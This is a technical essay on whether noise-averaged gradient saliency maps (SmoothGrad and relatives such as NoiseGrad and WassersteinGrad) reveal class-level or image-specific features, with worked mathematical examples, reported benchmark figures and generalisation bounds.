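# Do noise-averaged gradient saliency maps show features of the class or of the single image?

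## Saliency maps, noise averaging and the question asked

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by its influence on a classifier's output for one class. People who build or audit neural networks use these maps to see which parts of a photograph mattered when a network labelled it "gazelle" or "fireboat". The simplest map is the derivative of that output with respect to the pixels. It usually looks speckled, with bright dots all over the frame, somewhat denser on the object. SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, averages the derivative over many noisy copies of the image, which removes much of the speckle and makes different pixels stand out. Do those pixels mark features that the network uses for the whole class, or features specific to the one photograph?

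### From a class score to a map

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The network computes one score per class from these numbers and predicts the class with the highest score. Here $S_c(x)$ denotes the score of class $c$ on image $x$.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear classifier, which is easy to interpret. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so raising pixel $i$ by one unit changes the score by its weight $w_i$, regardless of the rest of the image. The weights are the same for every image, so a map of them contains no information about any single image.

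A deep network is different, because the effect of one pixel depends on all the others. Simonyan and his co-authors therefore replaced the network, in the close neighbourhood of one image $x_0$, by its best linear approximation. The weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives

$$w_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} \quad \text{at } x = x_0.$$

The array of these derivatives is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, or the raw gradient for short. An entry of 0.2 means that a tiny increase in that pixel value raises the class score by 0.2 times that increase. One backward pass through the network, as used in training, computes every entry. To make a picture, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel.

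In the same paper, the researchers made a second kind of picture by starting from a blank image and changing its pixels step by step to raise the class score, with a penalty on large pixel values. The result shows how the network represents the class and, in their words, "is not specific to any particular image". They called the saliency map image-specific. So when they introduced the raw gradient map for these networks, they presented it as a description of one image and used the other kind of picture to show the class.

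The raw gradient is speckled, but it does carry information about where the object is. Simonyan's group used it to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localisation contest, with an error rate of 46.4 per cent at five guesses per image. The winner's error rate was 29.9 per cent, but that system was trained on object locations, while the Simonyan group's was trained only on image labels.

### Where the speckle comes from

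Several explanations compete, and they disagree about whether a method that removes speckle also removes information.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed that the derivative fluctuates sharply at small scales. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A network of such units is linear in patches, so the gradient stays constant within a patch and jumps at its border. The team tracked the derivatives for one pixel while moving the whole image a short way towards a noisy copy, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The first and last images look identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for that pixel still swung by a significant fraction of the largest entry in the gradient.

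In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced some of the speckle to max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small block. On the backward pass, the whole gradient goes to the position that held that value and none goes to its neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard. The pattern of extra fine-grained signal also appeared in an untrained network, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly changed it. This is good evidence that part of the speckle doesn't depend on what a network has learned.

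Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, suspected irrelevant features instead. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after covering the upper left corner of each training image with a different patch of random pixels. The patch was no help in identifying the class, yet raw gradient maps still highlighted it, and they concluded that such maps can be untruthful. That seems too strong, because a nonzero derivative in the patch correctly indicates that the score would change if the patch did; the network never learned to ignore that corner. The experiment does establish that a map can mark pixels that carry no information about the class, but Kim and colleagues warn that it does not show that all speckle is of this kind.

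The remaining possibility is that the speckle accurately reflects the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained networks that differed only in how sharply their activation function bends. The closer the function was to a true ReLU, the more speckled the maps were, on average over ten training runs per dataset. In their account, the speckle belongs to the function that the network computes, and a method that smooths it away explains a smoother function instead. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a derivative can be true of the network and still be useless for recognising a gazelle. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, still call it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or results from the limits of the method.

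### The SmoothGrad recipe

The procedure needs no retraining and no change to the network.

1. Choose an image $x$, a class $c$ and a noise level $\sigma$.
2. Make $n$ copies of the image and add to every pixel value of every copy its own random number, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Compute the raw gradient of the class score for each copy.
4. Average the $n$ gradients, pixel by pixel.

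In symbols, with $M_c$ for the raw gradient map and $\varepsilon_k$ for the noise in copy $k$:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that the maps changed little beyond 50 noisy copies. They recommended noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, or about 25 to 51 for values from 0 to 255, but noted that the best level depends on the image. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, this is ten to twenty times the noise in their demonstration of how the derivative jumps, so the average includes images that a person can easily tell from the original.

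The settings researchers use have changed little since. Bacha and George used 50 noisy copies with 10 per cent noise for photographs of everyday objects, and 30 copies with 5 per cent noise for CIFAR-10. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 20 copies and a $\sigma$ of 0.1.

Papers define SmoothGrad differently. Smilkov's formula averages signed gradients, and any absolute value is taken afterwards, for display. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes the absolute value of each gradient before averaging. If a pixel's derivative is +4 in half the noisy copies and −4 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the average of the absolute values is 4. Here, "SmoothGrad" means the signed average.

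The original evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov's team ran it on Inception v3, an image network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, and looked at a random sample of 200 images. They found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than raw gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. The gain was largest for objects on a plain background. They also judged, from pictures with two objects, that the smoothed maps told the classes apart better. They acknowledged that there was "no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation". They conjectured that smoothing works because it averages out fluctuations in the derivatives, but allowed that noise might instead affect some textures more than others.

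Their figure on noise levels could help answer the class question, because it shows five photographs of gazelles, each at a series of noise levels. The team used it to choose $\sigma$ and did not compare the gazelles with each other.

### Three other maps

Three other methods appear in the same experiments as SmoothGrad. Input×Gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) justifies this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual image, then multiplies each entry by the difference between the two images at that pixel. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the method of the same name, which weights the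 last convolutional layer's activations using the gradients that reach that layer, then sums them into a coarse map of the regions that matter to the output.

Integrated Gradients addresses a problem unrelated to speckle, which is that the gradient can be zero even when the input affected the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than it would be at an input of 0. With 0 as its baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes that full difference of 1 to the input.

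### Class part, image part, network part

A pixel in a saliency map can score high because the feature under it matters for the class in general (the class part of the score), because it matters only in this picture (the image part), or because it matters only to this particular network (the network part). In the last case, a second network trained on other data or from another random starting point would have given a different score. This split is a way to sort the evidence, and none of the papers above uses it.

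Take one pixel position, two photographs of the same class, and two networks from separate training runs.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Network B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The common value is 3. Images 1 and 2 average 4 and 2, so their effects are +1 and −1. Networks A and B also average 4 and 2, so their effects are +1 and −1 too. The parts again add up exactly, giving 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 for image 1 under network A and 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 for image 2 under network B.

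Real maps will be less tidy. If network B had given 1 and 3 instead of 3 and 1, network A's value would be higher for the first image and network B's for the second, so no fixed image effect could describe both. This kind of leftover variation belongs in the network part, because retraining changes it.

If smoothing removes only the network part, both networks give 4 for image 1 and 2 for image 2. If it removes only the image part, network A gives 4 for both images and network B gives 2 for both. Only the second change makes the map more about the class, but in both cases the score for image 1 under network A drops from 5 to 4. Smilkov's team inspected maps from one network, one photograph at a time, so when a map lost its speckle they could not tell whether smoothing had removed the network part or the image part.

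Retraining the network and comparing maps of the same image would tell these two cases apart, but it would not separate the class part of a map from the image part. In the first case, the two networks' maps match perfectly while the two images still differ by 2.

A value shared by all images of a class does not necessarily reflect a feature of that class. If the max-pooling checkerboard falls on the same pixels in every photograph, it will appear equally in the shared values for gazelles and fireboats. Only a comparison with other classes would reveal this.

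Another, more practical obstacle is that averaging a pixel over a class makes sense only when the objects line up. A network might respond to the eye in each of ten photographs of gazelles, with a score of 10 at the eye and 0 elsewhere. If the eye is at a different pixel each time, the class average is 1 at each of those ten pixels. Subtracting that average then attributes 9 of the 10 points at each eye to the single image, even though the network used the same feature in all ten. Handwritten digits centred in a small frame nearly line up, but objects in ordinary photographs do not. Bacha and George remark that objects in Pascal VOC, a standard collection of everyday scenes, are not always centred.

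Even when images are perfectly aligned, their gradients can differ in sign. Smilkov and colleagues note that a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one. Averaging the two signed maps may cancel out the ball. Kim and colleagues avoid both the alignment and sign problems by requiring only that maps for images of one class highlight similar features, wherever those features lie in the frame. They checked this by eye, so the answer depends on what the viewer counts as similar.

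## What averaging over noise does to a gradient

The SmoothGrad average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the class score, and the noise level sets the strength of the blur. For functions simple enough to work out by hand, we can use this to calculate what smoothing removes from a map and what it adds. We can also check whether the part it removes has to be specific to the image.

### The gradient of a blurred score

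Let $f$ stand for the score of one class and $z$ for Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. The blurred score is the average score over all possible noisy copies of the image:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+z)].$$

Brightening one pixel of the original by a small amount brightens the same pixel of every copy by that amount. The slope of the average score is therefore the average of the slopes:

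$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+z)].$$

The right-hand side is what SmoothGrad would give with unlimited noisy copies of the image. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) contains a proof that also covers ReLU networks, whose raw gradient is discontinuous. The blur acts on the score as a function of pixel values. It doesn't mix neighbouring pixels, as blurring the photograph would, because each pixel value gets its own noise.

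A second form of the same quantity needs no derivatives of the network. The blurred score is a weighted average of $f$ over all images, and the weights form a Gaussian bell centred on $x$. Moving $x$ moves the bell, and differentiating the bell multiplies each weight by $z/\sigma^2$. This gives

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z\, f(x+z)]}{\sigma^2},$$

which mathematicians call Stein's lemma. One could compute a SmoothGrad map by adding noise, recording the score, and checking for each pixel whether the score tended to rise when the noise brightened it. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that the result equals the slopes of the best-fitting linear function over the whole cloud of noisy copies. A version of LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to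 the network's outputs near one input, computes exactly those slopes.

Real maps average a limited number of noisy copies, and the sampling error shrinks with the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many copies cuts the error to a tenth. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) derives the same rate for a related family of methods. But as the number of copies grows, the map converges to the gradient of the blurred function $f_\sigma$, not of the original $f$. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) therefore describes the estimate as unbiased for the blurred function and biased for the original. *AdaptGrad* (2024) expresses the same point as a convolution whose value $\sigma$ determines. Two researchers who choose different noise levels are explaining two different functions,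 which is a good reason to follow Sarpong and Commey and report the noise distribution with the map.

### A ripple on a shared slope

Imagine an image with a single pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1, and the score

$$f(x) = x + 0.3\sin(10x).$$

The score rises with a slope of 1 and has a small ripple on top. The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.3, but it dominates the raw gradient, $1 + 3\cos(10x)$, which swings between −2 and 4.

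Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the cosine by $e^{-50\sigma^2}$ and leaves the 1 unchanged. The cosine's amplitude falls from 3 to 1.82 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and to 0.41 at $\sigma = 0.2$. The SmoothGrad paper recommends the range between these two noise levels. With 50 noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.2$, the estimate at $x = 0$ would still vary by about 0.29 from one batch of noise to the next.

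Two photographs of the same class, one with $x = 0$ and one with $x = 0.31$, have raw gradients of 4 and about −2. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.2$ changes these to 1.41 and 0.59, much closer to the slope that both photographs share. People who hope that smoothing brings out class features have this effect in mind.

It works here, provided that every network trained on this class would learn the same ripple. If the crests fell elsewhere after a second training run, the ripple would belong to the network part, and smoothing would have made the map less dependent on the training run. The factor $e^{-50\sigma^2}$ is the same in both cases, so we cannot use the formula to distinguish them.

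### Credit for an absent feature

Smoothing can also add something. Suppose that a class score responds to whichever of two features is stronger, say horns or a striped flank:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2).$$

A photograph at the point (1, 0) has horns and no visible stripes. Its raw gradient is (1, 0), which attributes the score entirely to the horns. In each noisy copy, the gradient is 1 for the feature with the larger value and 0 for the other, so a feature's smoothed score is the probability that its value is the larger one. For the horns, this is $\Phi(1/(\sigma\sqrt{2}))$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

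| Noise level | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

A photograph with stripes and no horns gives the same scores with the two features swapped. Each feature averages 0.5 over the two photographs, and the distance of each score from that average falls from 0.5 to 0.42, 0.26 and 0.06. So the image part shrinks and the map becomes more like the class average. But the map also gives stripes a positive score in a photograph that has none, which researchers call feature leakage when they find it in the maps of trained networks.

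The size of the leak depends on the gap between the two features relative to the noise. At $\sigma = 0.2$, an absent feature that trails by 1 gets a score of 0.0002, while one that trails by 0.2 gets 0.24. So at the usual noise levels, this simple function leaks only when the two features are nearly tied.

ReLU units behave the same way. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, note that if the input to a ReLU unit varies around a value $Z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the unit is open with probability $\Phi(Z/\sigma)$, so a unit that is shut for the original image contributes in some of the noisy copies. They built such soft gates into the backward pass, which removes the need for noisy copies. They then measured how much each map concentrates on the target class's part of a mosaic of photographs. On a ResNet-50, a standard image network,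 the raw gradient scored 0.634, SmoothGrad 0.640 and the soft gates 0.746. Pixel noise evidently does more than soften the gates, and in this test it hardly helped to single out the class.

### Very large noise

If the slope of the score never exceeds $L$, the smoothed gradient changes by at most $L/\sigma$ per unit of distance between two images, according to a lemma in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024). Agarwal and colleagues give a bound of $L/(2\sigma)$, which can't hold in general. For $f(x) = |x|$, whose slope never exceeds 1, the smoothed gradient changes near zero at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$.

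As $\sigma$ grows without bound, the maps of any two images for a given class converge. In the limit, every image gets the same map for the class "gazelle", whether it shows a gazelle or a fireboat. The map is then class-level, but agreement across images doesn't make it informative, since a program that returned one fixed random picture for every gazelle would achieve the same agreement.

In the horns-and-stripes example, the limit, (0.5, 0.5), happens to describe the class sensibly. For a real network, the copies with that much noise are almost pure static, unlike anything in the training data, so the map shows how the gazelle score responds to static. If $f$ is a probability rather than an unbounded score, the map also fades as $\sigma$ grows, because no entry can exceed $0.8/\sigma$.

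*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2024) gives some evidence of how much noise is too much in practice. The researchers tracked how uncertain a ResNet-50 became as they added noise to photographs. On ImageNet, uncertainty rose and then fell, so the network grew more confident as the images lost content, although one would expect uncertainty to rise until the network was guessing. On a set of food photographs, it levelled off early. The researchers capped the noise just before uncertainty stopped rising, because the maps looked worse beyond that point.

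However, the bound is too loose to be useful at ordinary noise levels. Two photographs that differ by 0.3 in a typical pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, are about 116 units apart over 150,528 values. At $\sigma = 0.2$ the lemma limits the difference between their smoothed gradients to $580L$, but two gradients of length at most $L$ can never differ by more than $2L$. The noise would need a standard deviation of more than about 58 times the full pixel range before the lemma gave a tighter limit than that. If SmoothGrad maps of two gazelles look alike at the recommended settings, the similarity must depend on the network and the photographs, because the noise alone doesn't guarantee it.

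### Signed, absolute and squared averages

The blurred-score identity covers signed gradients only, not averages of absolute or squared ones. The squared average obeys a different rule:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\partial f)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\partial f])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\partial f).$$

A pixel can therefore score high because its slope is consistently steep or because it fluctuates. We can compare the rippling pixel from the first example with a second pixel whose slope is 1.5 everywhere, under enough noise to average out the ripple.

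| Average of | Rippling pixel | Steady pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gradients | 1 | 1.5 |
| Absolute gradients | 2.02 | 1.5 |
| Squared gradients | 5.5 | 2.25 |

Squaring the gradients before averaging them keeps the fluctuation that SmoothGrad was meant to remove, but spreads it more evenly. At the crest and trough of the ripple, the raw squared gradients are 16 and 4, and their averages at $\sigma = 0.2$ are 6.3 and 4.7. Squared maps of different photographs can therefore also grow more alike, but the similarity largely reflects how much the gradient fluctuates around each image.

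Signed averages can also miss pixels that affect the class score. If the score depends on a pixel as $f(x) = -(x-x_0)^2$ and the pixel already has the value $x_0$, which maximises the score, then brighter and darker noisy copies have opposite slopes. The signed average is therefore exactly zero, while the squared average is $4\sigma^2$. Mehrpanah and colleagues show the general rule that signed averaging over noise centred on the image detects only the part of the score that responds in opposite ways to brightening and darkening. If every pixel in a photograph had the value that maximised its class score, the SmoothGrad map would be blank.

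They also compared the two kinds of average on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches. In the insertion test, which adds pixels in the order that the map ranks them and measures how quickly the predicted class recovers, signed SmoothGrad scored 0.230 and the squared version 0.375. In the deletion test, where lower is better, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.213 and 0.209. Part of the insertion gain probably comes from the ranking, since a signed ranking puts the most influential pixels of one sign at the bottom. The test scores one map of one photograph at a time, so it cannot show whether squared maps contain more features of the class.

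For the $\max$ function, the choice of average doesn't change how much credit an absent feature gets, because every gradient entry is 0 or 1.

### Which frequencies survive

Mehrpanah and colleagues generalise the ripple example. Any reasonably behaved score can be written as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency $\omega$, the number of full waves as a pixel value rises by one unit. Taking the derivative multiplies a wave's height by $2\pi\omega$, so fast waves gain the most. This is their explanation for the speckle in raw gradients. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies each wave by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$, which suppresses fast waves. The two steps together weight each wave by

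$$\omega\, e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2},$$

up to a constant. This weight is small for very slow and very fast waves and peaks at $\omega = 1/(2\pi\sigma)$. Engineers call such a thing a band-pass filter. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1 the peak lies at 1.6 waves for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.8 waves for $\sigma = 0.2$. The filter thus favours changes in the score that take about a third to two thirds of the range from black to white to go from trough to crest.

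Changing $\sigma$ moves the band, which can change how pixels rank. At $x = 0$, the rippling pixel has a raw gradient of 4, while a pixel with a steady slope has a gradient of 2 at every noise level. Averaging at $\sigma = 0.1$ lowers the rippling pixel's gradient to 2.82, so it still ranks higher, but at $\sigma = 0.2$ its gradient is 1.41 and it ranks lower. The order flips at about $\sigma = 0.15$, in the middle of the recommended range, so a researcher who tries several noise levels and keeps the best-looking map is choosing between contradictory rankings.

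The paper states its proposition about contradictions for squared gradients, but the derivation is flawed. In its formula, the contribution of a fast wave vanishes as the noise grows, when in fact part of it remains. For example, the square of $3\cos(10x)$ is $4.5 + 4.5\cos(20x)$, and averaging over noise removes only the second term, so the 4.5 remains at any noise level. The formula would be correct if the gradient were smoothed first, then squared and summed over all positions. The paper's ResNet-50 maps do show averages of squared gradients changing with the noise level, but this needs another explanation. The band-pass account is sound for the signed average.

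### Does a high frequency mean one image?

Suppressing fast waves does not necessarily bring out features of the class. The argument that it does assumes that fast waves reflect quirks of single images and that slow waves reflect what a class has in common. Two small examples show that neither assumption is safe.

Suppose first that every image of the class has $x = 0$ at the rippling pixel, as may happen near the edge of a centred digit. Then the value at that pixel is 4 in every raw map and 1.41 in every smoothed map at $\sigma = 0.2$. The 2.59 that smoothing removed was common to all the images.

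Suppose next that one feature counts only in the presence of another, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. The gradient for the first feature is $x_2$. It is 1 in a photograph that contains the second feature and 0 in a photograph that doesn't. Independent noise averages out of this expression completely, so the smoothed values are also 1 and 0 at every noise level. Here the difference between images survives any amount of smoothing. (The slope of this function has no upper limit, which is why the large-noise lemma doesn't apply to it.)

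Mehrpanah and colleagues note that frequency in their sense concerns the response to a pixel's value and need not match fine detail in the picture, although they found that the two often go together. They also warn that frequencies are comparable only within an image. A clear sky gives low-frequency maps at many noise levels, and the background behind a car may also give them at a high noise level, but the two results would not mean the same thing. They leave finding attributions that generalise across images to future work.

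Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learn high-frequency components later in training and that these components change more easily. If this also holds for image classifiers, smoothing probably removes mostly the part of the gradient that comes from the particular network. That would be useful, but it would not mean that the smoothed map shows features of the class.

### Noise that crosses the decision boundary

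Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2022), in *NoiseGrad*, doubt that noise helps only by averaging out local fluctuations in the gradient. They observed that noise at the recommended 10 to 20 per cent lowers classification accuracy significantly, so many noisy copies must land across the decision boundary, the surface where the network's prediction changes. They suggest that SmoothGrad works because it collects gradients from around this boundary, where the class probability changes fastest.

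A few noisy copies near the decision boundary could dominate the average if the map uses the gradient of the class probability. In a two-class network that is 99.75 per cent sure of its answer, the slope of the probability is about a hundred times smaller than at 50 per cent. But many saliency maps use the class score before the network converts it to a probability, and that score need not flatten at high confidence, so the hypothesis is weaker for those maps. A direct test would average the gradients of the copies that the network still classifies correctly and compare the result with the average over the rest.

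If the hypothesis is right, a smoothed map shows what separates the class from the classes closest to it. The boundary between classes is the same for every photograph, but each photograph's noisy copies reach a different part of it, so two photographs of gazelles could still get quite different maps.

The idea led the group to a second way of adding noise, called NoiseGrad. It leaves the image unchanged, multiplies every weight of the network by a random number with mean 1, and averages the maps of the altered networks. One raises the noise level until accuracy has dropped by 5 per cent of the gap between its original value and chance, so a ten-class network with 86 per cent accuracy would drop to about 82 per cent. FusionGrad perturbs both the image and the weights, each at half its usual noise level, and the researchers found that ten samples of each were enough.

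The methods were tested on 256 images of handwritten digits pasted onto photographs. The backgrounds were spread evenly across the digit classes, so that only the digit indicated the class.

| | Scores fall on the digit (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Change under small perturbations (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 |
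| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 |

Most of the gain in finding the digit came from SmoothGrad alone, and the weight noise mainly made the maps steadier. This steadying effect did not carry over to larger photographs. When Satkiewicz and colleagues ran the methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, a closely related measure of sensitivity to small perturbations was 0.95 for the raw gradient, 0.64 for SmoothGrad and 0.86 for FusionGrad, so adding weight noise made the maps more sensitive.

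These scores all concern single maps. Still, NoiseGrad is relevant to the split into parts, because it varies the network while holding the image fixed. It should average out some of the network part, and there is no direct reason for it to change the image part. But it only roughly approximates retraining, because the altered networks are all close to one trained network, whereas a new training run may reach an entirely different solution.

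### Noise that moves the highlights

Pixel-by-pixel averaging makes sense if the noisy maps all highlight the same places with varying strength. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (April 2026), Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues argued that noise also moves the highlighted areas. They attribute this in convolutional networks to max-pooling. When noise raises a neighbour above the largest value in a block, the whole gradient moves to that neighbour, as in the earlier $\max$ example but with two positions instead of two features. They expect something similar in transformers, because noise can change which patches the network connects.

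Their evidence comes from a weather model for France with grid cells about 2.5 kilometres wide. They mapped how the rain forecast for Paris depended on high-altitude wind. At noise levels that worsened the forecast by less than 1 per cent, the map's centre of mass moved by 10 to 15 kilometres on average, or four to six cells. When they fed the model its own forecasts to look five hours ahead, the shift reached about 115 kilometres. A centre of mass can also move because faint scores spread over the frame, so this measure alone is not conclusive. They also computed how to turn the clean map into the noisy one with the least total movement of scores, and found that scores moved from one spot to the next in a regular pattern.

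Their alternative, WassersteinGrad, takes the absolute value of each noisy map, scales it to sum to 1, and finds the map whose scores would have to move the least in total to match all the noisy maps. If one noisy map has a single bright spot at position 10 and another has one at position 14, ordinary averaging gives two half-bright spots, while WassersteinGrad gives one spot around position 12.

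On 100 heavy-rain events, the new maps were much steadier than SmoothGrad's, about 21 times steadier on one measure for one-hour forecasts. At five hours they were only slightly more faithful, scoring 0.762 against 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.016. It's unclear how well the idea suits photographs. Position 12 is a good compromise for a drifting patch of wind, but if noise makes a classifier switch from one eye of a gazelle to the other, the compromise lies between the eyes, where neither map had a mark.

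If the displacement occurs in image classifiers, it complicates any comparison between photographs. Suppose the eye is four pixels further right in one photograph of a gazelle than in another, and each raw map marks a single pixel at the eye, so the two maps don't overlap. If noise scatters each mark over four pixels on either side, the smoothed marks are nine pixels wide and share five of them. A pixel-by-pixel measure of similarity would rise, and it would rise just as much if the second mark were in the same position but on a fireboat's funnel.

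## Proved limits on how much a smoothed map depends on training data

Training the network on a slightly different set of photographs would change its map for the same gazelle photograph. Several theorems bound that change, and some give a tighter bound for SmoothGrad than for the raw gradient. The proofs keep the photograph fixed and vary the training data, so they concern the part of a map that depends on the network.

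### Swapping one training image

The theorems grew out of the study of how learning methods generalise, and most of them use algorithmic stability. A learning method is stable if its outcome changes little when we replace one of its $n$ training images with a fresh image from the same source and train again. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) showed that a stable method does about as well on new examples as on the ones it trained on.

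A training image differs from a test image only because the network has trained on it, so replacing it in the training set turns it into a test image. The average gap between test loss and training loss therefore equals the average change in the loss on an image when that image is replaced. If no replacement can change the loss by more than $\varepsilon$, the gap can't exceed $\varepsilon$ either. The loss doesn't have to be a prediction error. Farzan Farnia of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and several co-authors use a loss that measures the error of a saliency map.

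Bousquet and Elisseeff quote an inequality, proved by Steele in 1986, that extends a bound for swapping one training image to two separately collected training sets, which differ in every image. If each swap changes a map by at most $\varepsilon$, maps from two independent training sets of $n$ images differ by at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ in root mean square. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, this limit is $224\varepsilon$ if both runs use the same random starting point.

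### Distance from the best network's map

Choi and Farnia, in *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, measure a map's error against an ideal. They write $f^*$ for the network that would do best on all possible test data, and $I(f,x)$ for the map that a method $I$ produces for network $f$ and image $x$. The interpretation loss is

$$\text{Loss}_I(f,x) = \lVert I(f,x) - I(f^*,x) \rVert_2,$$

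the straight-line distance between the two maps. They average this loss over the training images and over the test data, and call the difference between the two averages the interpretation generalisation error.

Choi and Farnia acknowledge that a small gap is necessary for a reliable map but not sufficient. For example, a network with an average loss of 2.0 on training images and 2.1 on test data has a gap of only 0.1, even if all its maps are far from the ideal. The same method $I$ also appears on both sides of the formula, so for SmoothGrad the loss compares one smoothed map with another. A method that returned the same picture for every network would have zero loss.

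There may not be a single best network to compare with. Suppose two pixels have equal values in every photograph. The scores $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ and $f(x_1,x_2)=x_2$ then agree on all of them, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Smoothing can't reconcile these maps, because both scores are linear and noise leaves their gradients unchanged. In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024), Gong, Zhang and colleagues use the same loss and argue that the ideal map is generally unique for classifiers trained in the usual way. Where it isn't, they propose averaging the maps of all the best networks. In the example, the average is (0.5, 0.5), and each network has a loss of 0.71.

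### When the smoothed bound is the smaller one

Choi and Farnia's bounds for the two methods share most of their terms. Up to constant factors, and with high probability,

$$\text{gap for the raw gradient} \le a + b\,P, \qquad \text{gap for SmoothGrad} \le a + b\,\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ shrinks as the training set grows, $b$ is the main term of a known bound on ordinary classification error, and $d$ is the number of input values. $P$ is the sum of the largest possible stretches of a signal after one layer, after two layers, and so on up to the last. Because of the extra factor $P$, Choi and Farnia conclude that a network needs more training data for good maps than for good predictions.

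The smoothed bound is smaller when $\sigma$ exceeds $\sqrt{d}/P$. With ten layers that don't stretch the signal, $P$ is 10. If each layer can double it, $P$ is 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046.

| | CIFAR-10 image | 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Input values $d$ | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| $\sqrt{d}$ | 55 | 388 |
| $\sqrt{d}/\sigma$ at $\sigma = 0.2$ | 277 | 1,940 |
| Noise needed if $P = 10$ | 5.5 | 39 |
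| Noise needed if $P = 2{,}046$ | 0.027 | 0.19 |

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so noise of 5.5 would completely obscure any photograph. In the non-stretching network, the theorem therefore favours the raw gradient at every usable noise level. In the doubling network, it favours SmoothGrad, but only barely for the larger image, at the top of the recommended range. The hidden constants could raise or lower these thresholds.

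The factor $\sqrt{d}$ looks like a by-product of the proof. By Stein's lemma, a SmoothGrad map is the average of $z f(x+z)$ divided by $\sigma^2$. Choi and Farnia bound how far the map moves when retraining changes the score $f$, using the full length of the noise vector $z$, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. But the map moves in one direction, and the noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of only $\sigma$. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2025), Ye and Farnia use this fact to get $1/\sigma$ at the corresponding step, instead of $\sqrt{d}/\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.2$, $1/\sigma$ is 5 for an image of any size, while $\sqrt{d}/\sigma$ is 277 or 1,940, depending on the image size.

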